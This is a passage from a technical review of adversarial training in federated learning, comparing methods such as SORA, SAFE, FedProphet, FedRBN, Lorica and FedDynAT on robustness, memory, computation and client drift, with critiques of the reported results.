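Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to how straight the loss surface is. Let $g$ be the pixel gradient at the random starting point, $p$ its signs, and $g'$ the pixel gradient at the finished adversarial example. The second gradient is almost free, because the backward pass for the weights only has to go one layer further. SORA keeps a running average $v$ of $p^{T}g'/\lVert g\rVert_1$, which equals 1 when the gradient has not changed along the way. The largest step for the next batch is then

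$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

with $\alpha_{\max} = 2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.02$. (For $v \ge 1$ it is simply $\alpha_{\max}$.) The more the surface bends, the smaller $v$ and the shorter the step. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$, so that the model cannot adapt to one size. The angle between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, they began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did.

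Teymourian and colleagues' most useful result is on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images, where SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and two established single-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, reached 1.9% each. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 classes, where SORA reached 18.6% and the other two reached 15.5% and 17.2%. They searched for settings that would make the older methods work on the pathology images, but found none that also worked well elsewhere. Most research on fast adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, where SORA nearly always took the longest allowed step and so had little to correct. A group of hospitals that chose a method based on its CIFAR-10 results could end up with a model with almost no robustness.

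A change in the weights, a reliance on faint patterns and a bent loss surface can all be parts of the same event, so the three explanations are compatible. The remedies differ in how well they would suit federated learning. Pan's rule requires held-out images and regular PGD-10 tests, but the server has no data for this, and a client with few examples can hardly spare any. SORA and the outlier penalty need neither. SORA also used the same settings on all datasets, which matters when nobody can look at the data to tune them.

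None of the three papers' main experiments used federated clients, so it is unclear how collapse behaves in a federation with these remedies. Averaging might even help, because a few collapsed clients might do little harm to the average. On Pan's line from robust to collapsed weights, robustness fell steeply only after 60% to 80% of the distance. But Pan's two sets of weights came from a single training run, and the models of clients with different data are likely to be further apart.

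### SAFE: single-step training on weak clients

Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, say they chose FGSM for a federated system because clients have limited computing power. The system is a brain-computer interface, which classifies electrical signals from scalp electrodes, for instance to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand. Each client holds one person's recordings, and a trusted institution such as a hospital runs the server.

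In SAFE, clients generate adversarial examples with FGSM, starting from the unaltered signal and changing it by 0.03 times its standard deviation. Because signals vary greatly between people, each client rescales the values inside its network using the mean and spread of the current batch, and keeps the associated parameters to itself during training. Clients also shift the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, compute the update there, and undo the shift. This takes another forward and backward pass, so, counting passes, a SAFE client does about three times the work of ordinary training, whereas PGD-10 would take 11 times.

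Jia and colleagues tested the system on five datasets with 8 to 14 people each, each time training without one person and then testing on that person. The accuracies below are averages over the classes, so that a frequent class does not dominate.

| Dataset | Classes | SAFE | Federated averaging | Ordinary training on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement 1 | 6 | 41.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
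| Imagined movement 2 | 4 | 53.5% | 43.2% | 50.8% |
| Imagined movement 3 | 2 | 78.1% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| Response to a stimulus 1 | 2 | 81.6% | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| Response to a stimulus 2 | 2 | 71.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

Robust federated models are rarely more accurate on unaltered inputs than an ordinary model trained on all the data in one place. This one was more accurate because of the rescaling. On the six-class dataset, adding only FGSM training to federated averaging lowered clean accuracy from 35.5% to 26.1%, while adding only the rescaling raised it to 42.3%. Both methods improved robustness, and combining them improved it more. Average accuracy under white-box attacks was 10.3% with neither, 20.3% with FGSM training, 12.9% with the rescaling, and 25.0% with both. Perturbing the weights as well raised it to 27.8%.

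The evaluation is stronger than that of many federated defences. Jia and colleagues attacked the models with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and two black-box attacks, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. AutoAttack is the most important test here, because training with FGSM from an unaltered input collapsed to 0% in Wong and colleagues' experiments, and testing with FGSM alone would not have revealed this failure. SAFE remained robust under AutoAttack. The small perturbation may have helped, since single-step training breaks down more easily as $\varepsilon$ grows.

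Other aspects of the study are weaker. The white-box figures average over attacks of different strength, so accuracy under the strongest attack must be lower than the average. The 27.8% figure is only 11.1 percentage points above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes. Jia and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps in their attack. They also did not test SAFE with PGD training in place of FGSM, so the experiments cannot show how much robustness is lost by using FGSM, which needs less computation. They report no training times for clients, so it is unclear whether the clients lacked the computing power for PGD. The recordings are short and the network is small, so a modern laptop might well have been able to run PGD training.

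### The expense outside federation

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation when an organisation has all its data in one place. Shafahi and colleagues report that, before more efficient methods arrived, one research group used 128 high-end graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs, and another used 53. Their own method took two days on four processors. Wong and colleagues reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four consumer cards, but only against changes of up to 2/255.

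Pan and Yao note that the most robust image models on public leaderboards increasingly train on hundreds of millions of artificially generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. One pass through 100 million images with PGD-10 would take as much computation as about 22,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, not counting the computation needed to generate the images. Pan and Yao also warn that such large artificial collections can come to resemble the test images and inflate the measured robustness, so some of the benefit may not be real.

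This partly supports Li and colleagues' claim that adversarial training needs massive data. The claim is true of the models at the top of the leaderboard but not of adversarial training in general, because every model in Pan and Yao's comparison, including those with about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

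## Memory: training robust models on weak devices

Reducing the compute needed for attack steps does not help a client whose memory cannot hold the model. Memory is a bigger problem for robust models than for ordinary ones, because adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, and the usual way to recover it is to train a larger network.

### Why robust models are large

An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that a change of 8/255 per pixel can erase or reverse. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore such patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provided on clean images. The model also has to classify every point in the perturbation set around each image correctly, which requires a more complex boundary between the classes. A network with more weights can fit that boundary better.

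The trade-off is clear when only some clients train adversarially. In *FADE*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. When every client trained adversarially, the model had 64.7% clean accuracy and 33.3% robust accuracy under PGD-10. When only 20 did and the other 80 trained normally, clean accuracy rose to 74.8% and robust accuracy fell to 19.2%.

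In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied model size instead. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 66.57% clean accuracy and 54.33% robust accuracy under PGD-20. VGG16, which needs five times the memory to train, reached 79.74% and 56.76%. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, a fivefold increase in memory raised clean accuracy from 25.64% to 46.56% and robust accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76%.

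On CIFAR-10, the larger model raised clean accuracy by 13 points but robust accuracy by only 2.4. A federation that cared mainly about robustness could have used the small network and lost little. The case for a large model is stronger on Caltech-256, where robust accuracy rose by almost half. Larger networks usually do better with ordinary training too, and the comparison includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain is specific to adversarial training.

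### Memory swapping

Training a network takes much more memory than using it. Besides the weights, a client has to store their gradients, the training algorithm's running values for each weight, and the intermediate results of every layer for the backward pass. Tang and colleagues estimate that training takes 302 MB for VGG16 and 1,130 MB for ResNet34, their large model for Caltech-256.

A client with less memory than this can still train by swapping. It keeps part of the network and its intermediate results in storage, such as a solid-state drive, loads each part when needed, and writes other parts back to make room. PGD hardly increases peak memory because its steps run one after another and can reuse the same space. But a client that uses PGD-10 on every example has to swap during 11 passes per batch instead of one.

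Suppose a client has 60 MB free for VGG16 and must read the other 242 MB from storage once per pass. At 1.5 GB/s, the slowest storage speed among the devices in the FedProphet experiments, each read takes about 0.16 seconds. Over a round of 30 batches, the client waits about 5 seconds with ordinary training and 53 seconds with PGD-10. Real swapping takes longer because the client also writes data back and the software adds delay.

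How often a client would need to swap is less certain. The devices in these experiments have between 1 and 16 GB of memory, far more than the 302 MB needed to train all of VGG16. But Tang and colleagues assume that other applications, such as 4K video playback, are running too, leaving training a random 0 to 20% of the memory. A 1 GB device could then never hold the whole model during training, and a 4 GB device could do so about six times in ten. A phone that trains only while idle and charging, as in the typical cross-device system that Avent and colleagues describe, might have much more memory free.

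Some earlier methods avoid swapping by giving each weak client a thinner copy of the network, with some neurons removed from each layer. The server then averages the parts the copies share. One such method, FedRolex, trained VGG16 to 67.14% clean and 54.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the small network. Making a thin copy robust does not make the full network robust, because they are different models.

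### FedProphet: one module at a time

FedProphet keeps the full network but cuts it into short runs of layers, called modules, which clients train in order.

1. The server adds layers to a module until one more would exceed the memory that every client has available, then starts the next module. VGG16 and ResNet34 both end up with seven modules.
2. Clients train the first module with a temporary output layer attached, which predicts the class directly from the module's output. The error of this prediction is the early-exit loss.
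3. When accuracy has stopped improving for 50 rounds, or after 500 rounds at most, the server fixes the module's weights.
4. Clients pass their images through the fixed modules and train the next module on the results, again with a temporary output layer. The last module uses the network's own output.

Every stage uses adversarial training. In the first stage, PGD alters the image, and in later stages it alters the features, which are the numbers that the previous module outputs. The attack steps therefore run only through the current module, which fits in memory.

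Training each module to resist attacks is not enough to make the whole network robust. Suppose an alteration changes a module's output a great deal, but only in directions that the temporary layer ignores. The early-exit loss stays the same, yet the next module receives a very different input. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises large features. If $z_m$ is the output of module $m$, and $W_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights of the temporary layer, the loss is

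$$\ell_m = \mathrm{CE}(W_m^T z_m + b_m,\, y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert z_m\rVert_2^2$$

where CE is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term makes the loss strongly convex in $z_m$, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $z_m$, then for any change $\Delta$ in the output

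$$\ell_m(z_m+\Delta) - \ell_m(z_m) \ge g^T\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

Adversarial training keeps the left side small. If no allowed alteration raises the loss by more than $c_m$, completing the square gives

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c_m}{\mu} + \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{\mu^2}}$$

A large change in the output would have raised the loss, so any change must have been small. The next module trains against changes up to this size, and so on to the last. If every module passes its test, the whole network is robust.

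The bound is very loose in practice. With $\mu = 10^{-5}$, the value in the main experiments, and a permitted loss increase of 0.1, the penalty by itself allows changes with a norm of at least 141. Raising $\mu$ from zero to $10^{-5}$ improved robust accuracy only slightly, and values of $10^{-4}$ or more could make training diverge. Tang and colleagues explain that the classification loss already curves upwards around most inputs, so a small penalty adds little.

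They also prove that robustness makes the early-exit loss a better substitute for the loss of the whole network. A module that trains on its own may otherwise discard information that later modules could have used. If both losses change little and smoothly when the features change, their gradients are both small and so cannot be far apart. The update that a module gets from its temporary layer is then close to the one it would have got from the full network.

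#### Adjusting the perturbation size

For images the bound ε is fixed at 8/255, but there is no natural bound for features. The proof calls for training each module against the largest change that can reach it. Tang and colleagues found that such large perturbations lowered accuracy severely or made training diverge, so FedProphet uses a fraction of the typical change:

$$\varepsilon_{m-1} = \alpha\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max \lVert\Delta z_{m-1}\rVert\right]$$

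The expectation is the average, over the clients' data, of the largest change that an attack on the previous module produced. The factor $\alpha$ starts low, for example at 0.3. Each round, the server compares the ratio of clean to robust accuracy with the final ratio for the previous module. It raises $\alpha$ by 0.1 if the ratio is more than 5% higher, which means the model is losing robustness, and lowers $\alpha$ by 0.1 if the ratio is more than 5% lower. The proof's guarantee no longer holds when training uses less than the largest change, so the evidence for the finished model's robustness comes from tests.

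On Caltech-256, this adjustment raised robust accuracy from 10.80% to 19.74% but lowered clean accuracy from 59.99% to 45.04%, so it mainly trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 56.98% to 59.22% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

#### Extra modules for stronger clients

A client with memory to spare trains the current module together with one or more later modules. The server assigns as many modules as the client can fit in memory and train in the time the slowest client takes to train one, so other clients don't have to wait. The stronger clients therefore train the early modules on a loss closer to that of the whole network.

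#### Results

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. About 80% of each client's data came from a fifth of the classes. Device types were equally common in the balanced setting, while weak devices were more common in the unbalanced one. All the models below were trained with PGD-10, and robust accuracy was measured under PGD-20 with ε = 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | Caltech-256, clean / robust |
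|---|---|---|
| Large model, end to end | 79.7% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 19.8% |
| Small model, end to end | 66.6% / 54.3% | 25.6% / 13.5% |
| FedProphet, balanced | 77.8% / 59.2% | 45.0% / 19.7% |
| FedProphet, unbalanced | 76.5% / 59.5% | 43.4% / 14.9% |
| FedProphet without extra modules | 71.7% / 57.2% | 14.7% / 7.9% |

FedProphet reduced the weakest clients' memory requirement by 80%, to 60 MB for VGG16 and 224 MB for ResNet34. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was two or three points lower than with end-to-end training, and its robust accuracy was higher by about as much.

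On unbalanced Caltech-256, FedProphet reached 14.93% robust accuracy, compared with 19.76% for end-to-end training. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' claim that FedProphet matches or exceeds end-to-end training on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting. FedProphet beat the small model by only 1.4 points on robust accuracy, but by 18 points on clean accuracy.

A shortage of strong clients hurts performance because FedProphet's success on Caltech-256 depended on some clients being able to train several modules together. In the last row of the table, where every client trained only one module at a time, the Caltech-256 model was worse on both measures than the small model, which needs about the same memory. For a task this hard, a federation made up entirely of weak devices would have done better to train the small model.

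FedProphet trained 2.4 and 1.9 times as fast as end-to-end training with memory swapping in the balanced and unbalanced settings on CIFAR-10, and 10.8 and 7.7 times as fast on Caltech-256. A hospital server with a few gigabytes free would not need to swap, so it could not expect such speedups. The times come from emulated devices, mostly laptop and desktop graphics cards, with one phone chip in each of the two device pools. They include computation and storage access but not the time to send updates. FedProphet may use up to 500 rounds for each of its seven modules, whereas end-to-end training had 500 rounds in total.

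A client can also save memory by using smaller batches, or by recomputing intermediate results as needed instead of storing them. Tang and colleagues did not include either method in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 80% a client could have saved in these simpler ways.

#### FADE, the forerunner

FedProphet builds on FADE, an earlier method from much the same group. FADE also splits the network into modules with temporary output layers, but each weak client trains a random module in each round while the other modules are still changing. Using two modules cut memory by more than 40%, and using four cut it by more than 70%. However, Tang and colleagues counted only the weights a client loads, not the intermediate results, which can take up more memory than the weights.

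In the CIFAR-10 experiment with VGG-11, 20 clients trained the whole network and 80 trained one module at a time. With the network split into two modules, clean accuracy was 65.4% and robust accuracy was 32.2%, about the same as when all 100 clients trained the whole network. With four modules, these fell to 63.2% and 29.3%. FADE used a perturbation size fixed in advance for each module. FedProphet's adjustment rule removes the need to choose these sizes beforehand.

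### Leaving adversarial training to strong clients

Another remedy is to let weak clients skip adversarial training. Doing this naively loses much of the robustness, as the 19.2% in the FADE experiment shows. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedRBN to pass robustness from the clients that can run adversarial training to those that cannot.

It does so through batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature using its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the data:

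$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}} + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are trained weights and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network's features for adversarial images have different means and variances from its features for clean images, so a robust model works better with separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs. A client that never generates adversarial examples cannot compute the adversarial statistics, so FedRBN supplies them.

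1. Strong clients train on both clean and adversarial examples, and keep both sets of statistics.
2. Weak clients train on clean examples and keep the clean set.
3. The server compares the clean statistics of each weak client with those of the strong clients. It then estimates the weak client's missing adversarial set as a weighted average, in which the strong clients with the most similar data count most.
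4. The weak client holds the borrowed set $\mathrm{BN}_a$ fixed and trains the model to classify its clean images correctly with either set, using the loss $(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_c),y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_a),y)$, where $\mathrm{BN}_c$ is its own clean set and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5.

A weak client runs no attack steps and does about twice the work of ordinary training. The finished model uses the adversarial set to make predictions.

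#### FedRBN's own tests

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on clients whose images differed in style. One dataset combined five collections of digits, including handwriting and house numbers, and was divided among 50 clients. The other, DomainNet, had photographs, sketches, paintings and three other kinds of picture, and was divided among 30. Strong clients trained with PGD-7 and ε = 8/255.

When the share of clients training adversarially fell from 100% to 20%, robust accuracy on the digits fell from 62.0% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Total computation fell to 39% of its original level. On DomainNet, robust accuracy fell proportionally more, from 35.7% to 28.1%.

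Lending the statistics does little without the extra training in step 4. When only the clients with MNIST digits trained adversarially, lending alone gave 41.5% robust accuracy, and step 4 raised it to 58.5%. On DomainNet, when only the photograph clients trained adversarially, lending alone gave 12.8%, less than the 15.4% with the clients' own clean statistics, and step 4 raised it to 26.4%. Statistics from photographs apparently do not suit sketches unless the rest of the network adapts to them.

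FedRBN was less robust under AutoAttack, but it still scored 48.3% on the digits, against 32.9% for federated averaging with the same share of clients doing adversarial training. Hong and colleagues also compared FedRBN with using Shafahi and colleagues' gradient-reuse method on every client, at about the same total computation. Gradient reuse gave 47.1% robust and 63.6% clean accuracy, while FedRBN gave 56.1% and 86.2%. In this setting, full PGD training on a few clients made better use of limited computation than gradient reuse on all of them.

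#### Tests by other researchers

FedRBN did much worse in the FedProphet experiments. In the balanced setting, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.9%, 14 points below end-to-end adversarial training. On Caltech-256 it was 3.1%, falling to 1.4% when weak devices were more common. Its clean accuracy on Caltech-256 was 78.4%, compared with 46.6% for end-to-end adversarial training, so the model behaved much like one trained without adversarial examples.

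Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clients with enough memory for adversarial training. The kind of non-IID data may also matter. Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for clients whose images differ in appearance and explicitly excluded clients with different mixes of classes, which the FedProphet experiments used. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the FADE experiments had similarly skewed classes and 20 strong clients out of 100, yet FedRBN reached 53.1% on CIFAR-10, only four points less than when every client trained adversarially. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the gap was 21 points.

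FedRBN does not solve the memory problem either. As Tang and colleagues point out in *FADE*, a client that uses standard training still has to load the whole network. Skipping the attack steps avoids most of the swapping, but a device with too little memory for the model still has to do some.

#### How many clients need to take part

In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) varied the share of clients that train adversarially, which they call coverage. This is different from the surveys' complaint that adversarial training covers too few attacks. Fifteen clients trained simulated four-qubit quantum circuits to sort 8 × 8 pixel images into three classes. The clients trained for 50 rounds on clean data, then for 30 more with 0, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of them using PGD on half of each batch.

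When the digits were IID across clients, adversarial training on a fifth of the clients gave about half the gain of adversarial training on all of them. With adversarial training at ε = 0.1, accuracy averaged over attacks of all sizes up to 0.5 was 13.6% when no clients trained adversarially, 15.0% when 20% did and 16.3% when all did. The averages are low because every model failed almost completely against attacks of size 0.2 or more.

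El Maouaki and colleagues report a gain of about 15 points from 20–50% coverage for changes of up to 0.1. Their results at 0.1 do not support this for low coverage, where accuracy was at most 25%, compared with 24.7% without any defence. A 15-point gain there could only have come from smaller changes.

The benefit disappeared when El Maouaki and colleagues sorted the data by label, so that most clients held data almost entirely from one class. On Fashion-MNIST, with changes of 0.05 to 0.1, the model without adversarial training had up to 21% accuracy and the models with it had 1–12%. They suggest that clients with different classes send conflicting updates, and that adversarial training makes the conflict worse. A four-qubit circuit is a poor guide to how a network like VGG16 would behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few robust clients will always help the rest.

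### Adapters and prompts for pretrained models

Many federations now start from a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. Clients can then freeze its weights and train only a small addition, such as a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A variant called LoRA-FA also freezes one of the thin matrices and trains only the other.

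Freezing weights saves memory because the client no longer stores their gradients and running values. The frozen weights must still fit in memory, however. Each PGD step also has to run through the entire network, so computation falls by a smaller proportion than the number of trained weights.

Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured both on real hardware in *Lorica*. Their earlier system, Sylva, trains LoRA adapters adversarially across clients, and its successor, Lorica, uses LoRA-FA. They tested vision transformers (ViT) in three sizes and timed one pass over a client's data on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots.

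| Model | Measure | All weights | Sylva | Lorica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (smallest) | Memory | 1.04 GB | 0.89 GB | 0.63 GB |
| | Time | 17 min | 14 min | 13 min |
| ViT-B | Memory | 4.86 GB | 3.14 GB | 2.73 GB |
| | Time | 19 min | 15 min | 13 min |
| ViT-L (largest) | Memory | 11.43 GB | 6.63 GB | 5.37 GB |
| | Time | 40 min | 28 min | 23 min |

For the largest model, LoRA-FA trains only 0.4% of the weights, but Lorica still needs 47% of the memory and 57% of the time. The biggest saving is in the upload, which took 0.9 seconds instead of 48 because clients send only the adapters. The surveys lack device measurements like these. However, all the methods in the table train adversarially, so the measurements do not show how much adversarial training adds to ordinary training. The Orin is also not a weak device, since it has 32 GB of memory. Even with Lorica, the largest model would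 not fit on a phone with 4 GB.

In both methods, each client shares its adapter but keeps its own final classification layer, which can suit the client's mix of classes. Lorica's clients then retrain a few layers on clean images to recover clean accuracy. A small extra network selects layers whose retraining should do little harm to robustness. With 15 clients and ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Sylva had 59.0% accuracy on clean images and 55.0% under PGD attack, and Lorica had 60.8% and 57.5%. Federated averaging with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances the two kinds of accuracy, had 50.1% and 43.4%.

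Adversarial training with adapters still involves a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Raising the number of PGD steps in Lorica's training from 3 to 15 increased robust accuracy from 50.7% to 59.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 57.4%.

These accuracies may be unreliable, because Qi and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack than on clean images for one of the comparison methods, federated averaging with PGD training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 39.3% on clean images and 42.5% under PGD, and on traffic signs it is 60.2% and 69.0%. An attack should never raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Either the attacks were weak or the clean and attacked accuracies come from tests that are not comparable, and in both cases the reported robustness of Sylva and Lorica may be too high. None of the four attacks in this comparison was AutoAttack.

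Clients can also train prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the model receives along with its normal input. In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prompts adversarially for CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. In their main experiments, they measured accuracy rather than memory. They gave each client ten ImageNet classes that no other client had, with eight images per class, and trained for 30 rounds with three PGD steps.

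According to the FedAPT paper, a client with few classes cannot train against every attack the finished model could face. If it has ten of the 1,000 classes, its adversarial examples can only push an image towards one of the other nine, while an attacker can push it towards any of the 1,000. In FedAPT, the server therefore averages information about the class names from all clients and sends it back, so that each client's prompts reflect classes it has never seen.

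On ImageNet, FedAPT had 28.4% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, compared with 19.6% for the best of five other prompt methods. But the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound. Another strong attack, from Carlini and Wagner, reduced FedAPT's accuracy to 15.6%. So far, prompt tuning has shown much weaker protection than methods that train a whole network, although ImageNet is also a much harder task than CIFAR-10.

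The shared class information accounts for only part of FedAPT's lead. Over 11 datasets, this information added 1.8 points on average, while the full method was 11.3 points ahead of its competitors with eight images per class. But the lead shrank when each client had more classes. On ImageNet, it was 8.8 points with ten classes per client and 0.7 points with 100, and it disappeared when one client had all 1,000.

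## Communication: more rounds and diverging clients

Adapters make each upload smaller, but a client's total traffic also depends on how many rounds training takes. Adversarial training does not change the number of weights a client uploads per round, but it may require far more rounds, and the resulting model is often less robust than one trained on pooled data. Both problems are minor when clients hold similar data and grow when the data differ.

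### Robustness lost in federation

Zizzo and colleagues measured the loss in robust accuracy from federated training under nearly ideal conditions, with 51 equal clients. On the two easier datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the clients also uploaded after every batch, which left their models almost no time to diverge. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 38.58% with pooled data and 35.59% in the federation.

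*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) compared training on pooled data with training across five clients whose data were either IID or non-IID. In the non-IID version of CIFAR-10, each client held 92% of the images in two classes and 2% of those in every other class. Clients trained on PGD-10 examples with ε = 8/255 and made one pass over their data per round. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for both studies.

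| Study and data | Pooled | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, MNIST | 99.2% / 92.8% | 99.1% / 90.9% | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% / 80.4% | 88.7% / 69.4% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% / 38.6% | 70.3% / 35.6% | |
| Handwriting of 3,500 users | 82.1% / 37.2% | | 72.3% / 33.7% |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 75% / 42% | 74.5% / 42% | 67% / 36% |
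| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 75% / 44% | 75% / 44% | 68.5% / 36% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 84.5% / 72% | 84% / 72% | 84% / 58% |

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training across IID clients did practically as well as adversarial training on pooled data. Non-IID data lowered robust accuracy by 14 to 19% of its IID value. When the same networks were trained without adversarial examples, non-IID data had a smaller effect, lowering clean accuracy by 4 to 10% of its IID value.

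In the handwriting experiment, training failed to converge until clients began with few adversarial examples. Zizzo and colleagues had the same difficulty with pooled data and solved it the same way, so the failure doesn't show that federation breaks adversarial training. Federation did make the timing delicate, since raising the share of adversarial examples at round 400 instead of round 200 slowed convergence considerably.

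The finished federated model had 33.69% robust accuracy, compared with 37.21% for pooled training. The gap in clean accuracy was larger, at almost ten points. Federation may not account for all of it, since the pooled run used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Both robust accuracies fell by 10 to 20% when Zizzo and colleagues tested with 100 PGD steps and 40 restarts, so the figures above are too high.

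The result bears on whether adversarial training can work when each phone trains only a few times, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) raised as an open question. Training ran for 2,500 rounds with three clients per round, so each of the 3,500 users took part about twice on average, making one pass over their data each time. The many fresh examples apparently made up for much of the missing repetition, at least for handwritten characters.

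### Why client models drift apart

When clients have different data, local training moves their copies of the shared weights in different directions, which is known as client drift. Adversarial training adds to this drift because each client generates training examples by attacking its own copy. The copies are identical at the start of a round, but after a few batches they have different weaknesses, so the attacks produce different examples. Training on these examples moves the copies further apart, which makes the next examples differ even more. For instance, a client with mostly cat and dog images learns to withstand changes that make the model mistake cats for dogs, while a client with ship and lorry images learns to withstand different changes.

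Zhu and colleagues measured drift as the distance between a client's weights and the average weights, and found that it grew as the attacks used in training became stronger. This creates a dilemma, because training on stronger attacks makes a model more robust when all the data are in one place.

Two networks can have different weights and still process images similarly, so Shah and colleagues compared how corresponding layers responded to the same inputs. Their measure, SVCCA, is 1 when the responses are the same up to a linear transformation and lower otherwise. After rounds of 50 local passes, the scores were generally lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The difference was clearest in the later layers, while the early layers, which detect simple features, stayed similar. The scores come from only two of the five clients.

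Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *CalFAT* that under label skew, the kind of non-IID data in which clients have different mixes of classes, the differences between client models do not shrink to zero as the clients' datasets grow. Suppose a blurred photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog. A client whose pictures are 90% cats should label it "cat" with 90% probability, while a client whose pictures are 90% dogs should label it "cat" with 10% probability. Each model is correct for its own client, so their weights have to differ.

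One pass over local data can badly damage a client's model. Chen and colleagues gave five clients with skewed CIFAR-10 data the same well-trained model, and each trained it adversarially for one pass. Afterwards, one client's model had 97% clean accuracy on its best class and 0% on six of the ten. They did not run the same test with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the damage the adversarial examples caused.

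The attack itself can also vary between clients. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) replaces PGD with a small network, called a noise generator, that produces the alterations. It compares giving each client its own generator with averaging one generator across ten clients. Sharing a generator makes every upload larger but keeps the clients' attacks alike. A personal generator adds nothing to the upload and can fit the client's data more closely, though this may also increase drift.

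### Rounds and local passes

In Shah and colleagues' experiments on non-IID CIFAR-10 with five clients, ordinary federated averaging converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training took about 800. The number of rounds varies with the network. Adversarial training of VGG-9 took only 300 rounds with five clients, but it had not converged after 900 with ten.

The usual way to reduce the number of rounds is to have clients train for longer between uploads. In adversarial training, using 5 or 20 local passes per round quickly brought accuracy close to what one pass per round achieved after 800 rounds, but accuracy fell substantially as training continued. The table gives clean and robust accuracy with five non-IID clients.

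| Local passes per round | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% / 36.0% after 800 rounds | 83.5% / 58.0% after 150 rounds |
| 5 | | 80.0% / 53.3% after 50 rounds |
| 20 | 67.1% / 27.8% after 50 rounds | 74.1% / 47.0% after 50 rounds |
| 50 | 63.8% / 24.5% after 50 rounds | |

On CIFAR-10, training with 20 local passes per round left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy by eight points. Monitoring only clean accuracy would have made the longer local training look harmless. Longer local training does not save computation either, since 50 rounds of 20 passes make 1,000 passes over the data, more than the 800 needed with one pass per round.

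The best number of local passes depends on the setting. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained with 100 clients, each with only 500 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. Convergence was slow with 2 local passes and with 20, so they chose 5. Two passes over so few images is very little training.

*Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) claims that PGD training converges faster and more stably than virtual adversarial training when clients' data differ. Virtual adversarial training is a related method that alters inputs to change the model's output rather than to increase its loss. PGD training could still need more rounds than ordinary training, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim that adversarial training slows convergence.

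### FedDynAT

Shah and colleagues' remedy, FedDynAT, starts with long local training and shortens it as training goes on. They draw on earlier findings that the adversarial examples generated late in training matter most for the final model. Drift should therefore do little harm in the early rounds, when long local training saves the most communication. The number of local passes in round $t$ is

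$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}$$

rounded to a whole number. In their drift measurements, $E_0$ was 50, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and $F$ was 5, so the number of passes halved every five rounds. Clients made 50 passes per round in the first five rounds, 25 in the next five, and only one from about round 31.

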